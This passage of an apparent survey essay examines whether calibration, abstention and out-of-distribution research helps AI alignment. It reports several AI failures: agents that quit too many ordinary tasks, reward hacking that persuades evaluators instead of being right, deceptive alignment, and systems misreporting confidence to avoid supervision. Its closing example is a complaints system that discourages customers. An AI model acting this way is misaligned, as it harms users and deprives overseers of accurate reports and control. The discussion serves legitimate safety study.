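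Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work finds similar problems. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56%. When models answered questions that lacked essential information, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in just 27 of 471 cases. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about invented concepts, reports that models' behaviour on these is a good predictor of their behaviour on rare real ones.

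*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the latter. According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), recognising an unanswerable question takes a different signal from recognising a wrong answer, so a threshold on uncertainty about the answer is not enough to decide when to decline. Researchers are also changing the incentives for declining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) varies the reward for "I don't know" and states it in each prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. The improvement reported in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that reasoning training need not make models worse at declining.

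### Agents that can stop

An agent that uses software tools can do more damage than a chatbot, because it acts on its guesses. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 language models would stop before doing harm. In its 144 scenarios, the agent was given simulated tools, and its instructions left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions assumed the first was right and sent the money, which can't be undone.

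Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. A longer instruction that listed situations where they *must* quit, such as needing more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. In the Bitcoin case, the agent with the short instruction noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway, while the one with the longer instruction stopped and asked which address to use.

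The models varied widely around the average. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 1.78 to 2.11, and it quit only 12%. Most of the Llama models hardly ever quit, and their scores barely changed. Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The scenarios were designed to be risky and ambiguous, so stopping was often the right choice. The experiment does not show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary tasks it could finish safely.

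Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents can tell when they are likely to fail. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful attempts, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence, improved only slightly over this period, while accuracy rose considerably.

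Calibration improved noticeably, but any deferral threshold depends on agents being more confident in the tasks they complete correctly than in the ones they fail. The newer agents were no better at this on the assistant tasks, and some of the latest were worse, though it generally improved on the customer-service tasks. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing, which can help a reviewer but comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

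Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with more autonomy. A programmer can check a coding assistant's work before using it, so one that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings with nobody checking.

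## Ties to mainstream machine learning and the question of neglect

Most of this research has roots outside AI safety. In 1970, Chow published his rule for declining to answer, and the Brier score comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Bishop's likelihood filter of 1994 belongs to novelty detection, a field in which researchers also looked for machine faults when nearly all their recordings came from healthy machines. Statisticians worked on dataset shift through the 2000s. By 2013, computer-vision researchers were using the name "open-set recognition" for classification in which some test objects belong to no known class.

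By 2016, deep networks had become accurate enough for practical use on photographs and speech, but their confidence on inputs unlike their training data proved misleading. Methods had also become easy to compare, because nearly everyone trained on the same few public datasets and could treat one as familiar and another as foreign. The word "safety" was also new in this setting, and it attracted funders and readers worried about far more powerful systems. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes work on those larger risks as mostly theoretical before 2014. Experiments became more common afterwards, as deep learning showed what advanced AI might look like and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* attracted talent and money.

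### Grants and workshops

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, funded AI safety research in 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Proposals had to aim at making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" instead of more capable, according to Communications of the ACM. The institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy puts its own contribution at $1,186,000.

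Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. He was an established figure in AI, and Etopia News (2015) identifies him as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to his project summary, decision theory lets a computer account for "known unknowns", the uncertainties its designers put into the model. An anomaly detector is meant to catch what they left out. Dietterich later co-wrote the papers on outlier exposure and ImageNet-C.

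Percy Liang of Stanford (a different Liang from the one who proposed ODIN) received $255,160 for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. In his summary, he calls for assumptions that are realistic and empirically testable, much as "Concrete Problems" did a year later. But he still treated reliability and values as parts of one project, since the first obstacle he lists is that a driving system might do well on validation tests without understanding the human values behind the desired outputs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on "AI safety and alignment", partly to establish AI safety research as a field.

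Researchers then met at the main machine-learning conferences, in the "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshops of 2016 and 2017 and a 2019 workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed dividing AI safety into specification (giving a system the right purpose), robustness (withstanding changes and attacks) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system in use). Most of the methods described so far come under robustness and assurance.

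The overlap with ordinary machine learning was partly a diplomatic choice about how to present safety research. Hendrycks later wrote that he and his co-authors had aimed their 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* at academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The language of reliability suited both these academics and readers concerned about existential risk, but it made it hard to tell whether a paper was motivated by concern about hospital scanners or about human extinction.

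### The 2016 Tesla crash

Kendall and Gal motivated their work with two failures, the photo-labelling error that Amodei had also cited and the fatal crash of May 2016. They thought a better estimate of uncertainty would probably have prevented the crash.

Investigators put more weight on the people involved. A Tesla Model S struck a refrigerated trailer near Williston, Florida, on the afternoon of 7 May, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car's driver, who relied too much on the automation and did not react to the truck. It also found that the design of Tesla's system permitted this overreliance, as Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation,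 Lack of Safeguards, Led to Fatal Tesla Crash* (2017) reports. A separate federal investigation also concluded that the driver had relied too much on the assistance systems, which, according to Overdrive (2017), failed to brake when the trailer crossed the road.

The technical failure was real, but an uncertainty estimate would have helped only if the car had acted on it in time. An inattentive driver may miss a warning. A car that brakes whenever its uncertainty is high will brake mostly for harmless things, because real hazards are rare, and unnecessary braking is dangerous on a fast road.

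After a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, NTSB investigators also faulted Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. Enforcing such a limit is a form of OOD detection, though a map of roads with crossing traffic might work better than a score computed from camera images.

### Critch's scores

In 2020 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, rated ten research fields by how much they contribute to "existential safety", which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity comparable to extinction. He had formed his views while writing a report with David Krueger that, according to CHAI (2020), relates 29 research directions to existential risk. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Neglect, in his sense, is the shortfall of technical progress relative to what he thinks is needed, however fashionable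 the field may be. Five of the ten fields, each scored out of 10, were:

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch scores the field low on helpfulness because he thinks progress on robustness will mostly help companies deploy more AI more quickly. His second reason is that its researchers seldom reflect at length on human values or the structure of society, which he thinks leaves the field "collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies it will help build". He praises Dietterich for a 2018 paper on robust human organisations as an exception, but notes that it had only eight citations. He still rates the field 4/10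 for what a researcher can learn from it, because society also faces changing inputs.

A separate argument about neglect is that companies will pay for robustness whatever anyone else does, because they can't sell products that fail outside the laboratory. Critch makes a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where he thinks robustness had been somewhat neglected.

Critch's deployment argument depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a driving system once it makes fewer than one serious error per million miles. Research that gets it there two years sooner brings the release forward, but the released system is no safer. Now suppose the company weighs reliability against speed, and releases once its scores for the two add up to 10. Without the research, it would have released at 5 and 5. If the research raises reliability to 6, the company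 can release when speed reaches 4, so the product comes out earlier and is more reliable. Critch answered this objection by saying that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. He concluded that the research does little directly for humanity's long-term future, not that it was harmful.

Even if he is right, a company can apply a threshold only to what it measures. Miller and colleagues found that tumour classifiers that were equally accurate at familiar hospitals differed widely in accuracy at a new one, so a company that tested only on familiar samples could have released any of them. Research that exposes this kind of failure changes what the company measures, and so can make the released product safer.

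Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's scores for a newsletter on alignment research, disagreed with the ranking. He had earlier put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that try to do the wrong thing at 10%, assuming nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because he thought existing incentives were strong, so he and Critch may agree about incentives. Shah suspected that they differed over governance, since he was much more optimistic than Critch that society's default solutions would be enough. If so, Critch's 1/10 reflects which risks he considers largest more than the quality of robustness research.

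The neglect forecast is easier to check, because it predicts technical progress. A score of 1/10 means that by 2030 almost nothing important will be missing. The evidence up to 2026 does not point clearly that way. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of AI agents has lagged behind their accuracy. Even the best detector accepts most of the foreign images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Funders outside industry also continue to pay for such work. An NSF programme on safe AI, funded with US public money, includes a project that stress-tests self-driving software in rare but realistic situations. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", which refers to 99.999% reliability.

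### Safety scores that rise with capability

If commercial progress improves a safety property anyway, scores on tests of that property should rise as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how far this happens. They worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores go up and advertise the result as safety research. The idea for the study came from Hendrycks, who had helped create several of the tests and methods described earlier.

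They began with 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and 26 chat models. After putting all the tests on the same scale, they looked for the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then compared this score with each safety test using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. If the two ranks of model $i$ differ by $d_i$, and there are $n$ models without ties,

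$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences between their ranks sum to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/60$, or 80%. Instead of the capabilities score, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy for image classifiers and, for the calibration of chat models, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They count a correlation below 40% as low, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models looked safer.

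| Safety test | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Chat | 20.1% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Image | 15.2% |
| Brier score | Chat | 95.5% |
| Brier score | Image | 98.5% |
| ImageNet-A (naturally difficult photographs) | Image | 97.9% |
| PGD (pixel changes computed to fool the classifier) | Image | −41.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversations graded for human preference) | Chat | 78.7% |

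The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score includes accuracy. Let $C$ be a model's confidence and $a(C)$ its accuracy at that confidence. For the top answer, the score splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(C)\,(1-a(C))\big]$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model is nearly always right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims certainty scores $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$, a much better score despite its overconfidence. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on one model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

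The result for ImageNet-A fits the linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. The opposite result for PGD is harder to generalise, because both figures come from 63 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Such training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which may explain why the PGD figure is negative.

Ren and colleagues did not test OOD detection. They say that anomaly detection lacks well-established benchmarks, although elsewhere they cite OpenOOD v1.5 as evidence that researchers in the field usually compare detectors on the same model. They doubt that this convention would survive once a score became popular. They point to corruption robustness, where Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a relative score that subtracts the error on clean images, but later researchers drifted towards measures more closely tied to capability.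 Ren and colleagues cite the CLIP paper for this, which is an odd choice because its headline result was a smaller gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

Earlier experiments fill part of this gap. Plaut and colleagues' results for chat models are consistent with the low correlation for calibration error in the table, but suggest that error detection improves with capability much more than calibration does. OOD detection may also improve with capability, since MSP worked better on ImageNet-OOD with a very large network than with a small one.

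### Useful without being neglected

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will persist as models grow. Their recommendation and Critch's argument from neglect are both advice about where to put effort, and neither makes finished work worthless. If a better training method stops a tumour classifier from failing at a new hospital, patients benefit whether a charity or the manufacturer paid for the research. A correlation across models also doesn't determine how a method affects any one of them. For example, temperature scaling can improve a network's Brier score without changing any of its answers.

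Requiring a clean separation from capability would also exclude much alignment research. MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues treat as an alignment test, correlates with capability far more strongly than calibration error does. Burden recounts Ben Garfinkel's more general point that people regard understanding an operator's intentions as part of intelligence, so capability and alignment are more entangled than they often appear. Ren and colleagues could reply that this entanglement is a reason for caution, because capability also brings dangers. More capable models had much worse safety scores on their test of hazardous biological knowledge, with a correlation of −87.5%. A robustness method that also makes models more capable could therefore reduce accidents but increase misuse.

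The commercial argument is also stronger for accuracy under distribution shift than for calibration and abstention. A company gains customers when its product keeps working in new places. It gains less from a product that often declines to answer, and little from publishing how often its model is wrong at 90% confidence. Developers of leading models rarely report calibration, and most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A funder who cares about neglect therefore has much less reason to leave calibration and abstention to industry than to leave accuracy under shift to it.

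## The argument that misalignment is a failure of generalisation

Critch thought that research on distribution shift would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, comes close to the opposite view. Benjamin Plaut works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch also worked, and co-wrote several of the papers on abstention described earlier. He argues that many safety failures, including misaligned behaviour, happen because a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

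1. Developers would not deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so a deployed system presumably behaved acceptably there.
2. If it behaves badly later, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment.
3. The system can detect that difference, or at least register it as uncertainty.
4. It can then act cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on an action known to be safe.

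If all four steps hold, better detection and more caution will reduce misalignment.

People usually define alignment by a system's aim, but Plaut prefers to judge it by behaviour because nobody can observe an aim directly. Suppose a designer wants a system to make as many paperclips as it legally can, but the system learns to make as many as it can, legally or not. It obeys the law while supervised, so by Plaut's standard it is aligned under supervision. When supervision ends, it breaks the law. Plaut counts the end of supervision as a distribution shift and asks whether the good behaviour will generalise across it. He offers this as a complement to the usual definition, and he still sees a significant difference between a system that tries to be safe and fails and one that doesn't try.

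Plaut recommends caution because some distribution shifts leave the right answer undetermined. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase in the way when it is deployed. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. More varied training could include vases, but no designer can anticipate every object. Constant human supervision would be too slow and too expensive, so he wants the robot to recognise the ambiguity and ask.

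### Earlier forms

In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as one of eight research problems. The task is to make a learning system detect when its training data do not determine how it should classify a new case, and alert its operators. The KWIK learner that predicted bar fights does this when it outputs "I don't know".

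In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how the ambiguity could affect a system's aims. Training selects a system for scoring well on an objective. If the system pursues an objective of its own, training guarantees only that pursuing it led to good scores on the training data. On other data, the two objectives may favour different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different objective behaves well in training because it expects that it would otherwise be modified.

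### Failures without a change of setting

Plaut calls his argument simplified and names exceptions, including faults too rare for anyone to notice before release. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, testers who run it 10,000 times have a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. Ten million uses will produce about 100 failures, even under the same conditions as the tests.

Another exception is a fault that developers saw and accepted. Plaut mentions this exception but gives no example, though false statements by chatbots seem to fit. He lists them as safety failures, yet they also occur in ordinary testing, and Kalai and colleagues blame them partly on tests that reward guessing. Plaut also excludes most privacy problems, as well as harm from interactions between systems that are each safe alone.

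Reward hacking is a more serious difficulty for this argument, because a system can learn it during training. The developer rewards some measure of success, and the system learns to score well on it without doing the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The evaluators would have said, mistakenly, that the systems behaved acceptably in training. The wrong answers can be explained without a later shift in distribution.

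Correct labels may not prevent this either. Ariana Azarbal reports on the Alignment Forum that training can increase a model's tendency to hack rewards even when every training outcome is labelled perfectly. The effect can appear even when the training and test examples come from the same distribution. It arises when the model learns from answers it generated in a different context.

A defender of the argument could reply that deployment always differs from training in some way. That makes the second step almost true by definition, but the argument then depends more on the third, because a detector has to pick out the difference that matters from thousands that don't. In the paperclip example, the system may start to misbehave because it has correctly detected that supervision has ended.

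### The coin at the right-hand wall

CoinRun is a simple video game that has become the standard test of whether a system can learn the wrong goal. The player starts at the left of a level and must jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

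Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable in the new setting, but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent would instead lose its competence and, for example, fall into the gaps.

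Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent saw and did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability averages over possible goals $R$, weighted by their prior plausibility, and the second averages over policies $d$ that pursue no goal. The agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is larger than the second on average. Suppose there are three equally plausible goals. An agent that wants to go right would take the observed route with probability 0.9, and agents with the other two goals would each take it with probability 0.01. The first probability is then 0.31. If policies without a goal produce the route with probability 0.06, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule gives "go right" a probability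 of 98%. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they relied on further tests, whose results fit "go right" better than "go to the wall".

Other games gave similar results. In one, agents were trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they were then offered a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89% of the time. Another game rewarded agents for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

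The distinction matters because the usual remedies for poor generalisation can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one predicting the effects of its actions and the other estimating reward. If the reward estimate is biased, more accurate predictions make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

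Researchers disagree about how far the result extends beyond games. Plaut knows of no demonstration outside them, but *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes one in which Gopher, a language model tasked with evaluating expressions with unknown variables, asked users redundant questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case comes close to the scale needed for a catastrophe, and that many depend on very simple systems. It also points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. That is a fair objection to extrapolating from CoinRun, but a model that can explain the right goal may still not pursue it.

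### Removing the ambiguity in training

The failure is easy to fix in CoinRun, where agents went for the coin far more reliably once Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. The maze agents needed more variation in training. Their goal was a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner, and they kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

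Liu and colleagues try to link such fixes to safety systematically. They divide distribution shifts by cause. One cause, spurious correlation, fits CoinRun well, because the non-causal link between the coin and the wall in the training data changes in use. They then look for methods that handle a shift and also serve a safety goal, and for shift and safety problems with matching definitions, where methods for either can be applied to the other. For example, training on a small selected part of a dataset creates the same mathematical problem as a biased sample. They count this as safety work because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced systems. Their survey covers four safety areas, which are security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy" (wide access to AI), so it supports a broad connection between shift and safety more than Plaut's specific claim about misaligned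 behaviour.

One method in the survey, distributionally robust optimisation, chooses the model $f$ with the lowest risk $\mathcal{R}_q$ under the worst distribution $q$ in a set $Q$:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{q\in Q}\ \mathcal{R}_q(f)$$

Suppose an agent that always moves right fails in 5% of levels with the coin at the wall and 60% of levels with the coin elsewhere. If only 2% of levels have the coin elsewhere, its average failure rate is 6.1%, which looks low. Its worst-case rate is 60%, so a method that minimises the worst-case rate would keep training the agent on those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a related idea, minimising worst-case regret, to agents like those in CoinRun. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in a level, so an impossible level has zero regret and training does not focus on it.

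Both methods require levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a designer must notice the ambiguity to know to include them. Plaut's argument is about ambiguities that nobody noticed.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, 2024) tested whether an agent could handle the moved coin by asking for help. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the wall and a second, the mentor, with the coin placed at random. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and at any step it could ask the mentor to choose its action. Since the cost of a mentor's time varies, the researchers compared methods that asked equally often.

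They began with five scores based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions, including the largest probability, or MSP. With each score, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, and the five results did not differ significantly. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended.

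The request rates are further evidence that these scores hardly changed under the shift. A threshold that would have triggered a request in 20% of training steps triggered one in very nearly 20% of test steps, and the same was true of other thresholds. Overall, the agent's confidence in its actions was about the same as in training.

The researchers next tested Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. It barely beat the action scores when applied to the raw image, but did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five action scores by a wide margin and roughly equalled Deep SVDD.

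Plaut summarises an unpublished follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level after a request. The simplest methods, a threshold on the largest action probability and a fixed chance of asking at every step, did best. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. The change in the rules probably explains the success of the action probability, an apparent reversal of the earlier result. A mentor who takes over at the wall can walk back to the coin, whereas one who chooses a single step returns control to an agent that tends to go right.

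Plaut interprets the fixed chance as a rule of thumb for asking for help when a level is taking a long time. With a 1% chance at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of having asked after 100 steps and a 95% chance after 300. Levels end early when the agent happens to touch the coin, so most requests come in levels that are going wrong. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If pursuing the wrong goal killed the player, waiting for signs of failure would be useless.

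The gains were also moderate at best. The average returns in Plaut's plots range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent seems to have collected the coin in most levels, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers compared 23 methods on 19 games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best on more than three tasks, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on the agent's outputs significantly beat Deep SVDD on ten tasks. The benchmark made CoinRun harder without moving the coin, so the detector's trouble is not limited to misplaced goals. However, Deep SVDD dates from 2018 and was the only dedicated OOD detector tested, so the results are poor evidence about what a detector designed for agents could do.

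### Why the moved coin is hard to detect

The test image differs from those the agent has seen only in how the coin, platforms and walls are arranged. The agent has seen these objects thousands of times. The coin covers very few pixels, while the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary widely from level to level. A detector that looks for unusual images has to tolerate that variation and still react to the coin's new position.

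The action probabilities, by contrast, reflect uncertainty about which action to take, and an agent that has learned to go right will put high probability on going right even when there is a coin on a ledge. A learner that kept both goals as possibilities would split its probability between stopping for the coin and running on, but ordinary training produces one policy and no record of the alternative. Averaging several agents may not help, because Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across repeated training runs. The members of an ensemble would all run right, and the ensemble's measured uncertainty would be low.

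Trinh and colleagues tested whether the information needed to detect the shift was available. They trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which no real designer could do, to decide when the agent should ask. The helper given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both helpers greatly outperformed every realistic method. The image therefore contains enough information to detect the shift, but the agent's features apparently don't represent the coin.

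That last conclusion may be slightly too strong for agents in general. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than if it had been invisible, so it seems to have had some effect on them. But the result agrees with what Li and colleagues found for the features of classifiers.

An agent can fail to use even an explicit signal that it is making mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an agent that had to visit coloured locations in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took the worst possible order, the agent followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent received its reward as an input, so it could in principle have worked out that it was going to the wrong places. But following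 had always been rewarded in training, so the agent had never needed to check its reward.

### Whether a misaligned system would ask

Even if detection works, the final step assumes that the system will respond with caution, and a system with the wrong aim may have reasons not to. If it expects a supervisor to stop it, it can report high confidence and carry on. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that the method is meant for training, which may continue during use, and not for catching such systems after deployment. In his view, the designer should build an agent that is unsure what its true objective is, so that asking for help is useful to the agent itself.

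An agent's incentive to ask which goal is right depends on how sure it already is. In a simple example, the agent has time to reach either the coin or the wall, but not both. Reaching the right one earns 10 points, reaching the other earns nothing, and asking first deducts 1 point. If the agent gives each goal a 50% chance of being right, guessing has an expected value of 5 and asking has a value of 9, so it asks. If it is 99% sure of the wall, guessing is worth 9.9 by its own estimate, so it doesn't ask. The incentive disappears once the agent is more than 90% sure, whether or not it is right.

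The reply therefore answers part of the objection. An agent like the one in CoinRun fails to ask because training left it with a single goal, not because it is hiding anything. An agent that still treated both goals as possible would have a reason to ask. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also lists agents that stay uncertain about their goals as a possible remedy. Misreporting becomes a problem only for systems that can predict how a supervisor will respond.

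For those systems, the reply moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. One agent might ask for help because it wants to learn its true objective, and another because asking earned reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem, in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. A developer who sees an agent ask at all the right moments in training can't tell from that why it asks. Whether the agent will keep asking once deployed is therefore another question about generalisation, which the argument was supposed to answer.

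The experiments do not settle the matter, because none of them tested the kind of agent that Plaut's reply describes. Trinh and colleagues trained their agent as usual and added the rule for asking afterwards. A direct test would train an agent to stay unsure between the coin and the wall, and see whether it still asked in levels where asking could stop it from reaching the goal it had come to prefer.

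## The objection that a reliable system can still have the wrong aim

The definitions of calibration, robustness and OOD detection all leave out what the system is trying to achieve. A system could therefore be calibrated, robust and good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and still competently pursue a goal nobody wanted. This objection to treating reliability research as alignment research would hold even if every method worked perfectly.

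### Intent and competence

The objection relies on a narrow meaning of "alignment" that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He repeated this definition in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, where his stereotypical case of misalignment was a system whose long-run goal is a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

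The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys its employer apples because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. Learning more about her tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. By this standard, the cleaning robot that washes an office pet with soap may also be aligned. Most of the failures described so far in speech recognisers, tumour classifiers and chatbots are failures of competence.

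Christiano also distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps erratically. In a malign failure, it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agent did on a very small scale when it ran past the coin. Like human incompetence, benign failures can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically favour the system's goals over people's. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, but he hoped to rule out malign ones. His list of promising techniques had once included Bayesian neural networks and other implicit ensembles, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic enough about them to drop them.

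The boundary between a failure of competence and a wrong aim isn't always sharp. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches every possible plan for the one that best satisfies the predicted preferences. A small error in the prediction is a failure of competence, but the search may find a plan that scores best because of the error and works against the person.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that the definition reclassifies urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment. One of his examples is a distribution shift in people. Human values may stop giving sensible answers in circumstances very different from those they developed in, and an AI that sincerely wants to help could create such circumstances. Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't decide which problems have priority. The wrong-aim objection therefore shows only that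 reliability research mostly addresses a different problem from alignment, not that the problem is unimportant.

### A case with nothing unfamiliar in it

Suppose a company trains an AI system to answer customers' complaints and rewards it for every complaint closed within a day. Arranging a repair closes 80% of complaints in time, while sending a reply that makes the customer give up closes 95%. So the system learns to make customers give up, although the company wanted the faults repaired. After release, it receives complaints from the same kinds of customers about the same products as in training.

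If a system closes complaints by discouraging customers, a perfect OOD detector would never raise an alarm when none of the inputs are out of distribution. The system predicts a 95% chance that each complaint will close, and 95% of them do, so its calibration error is zero. Making it robust enough to work equally well in a second country means it will discourage customers there too. If engineers let it pass difficult cases to a person, it will pass on the customers who refuse to give up.

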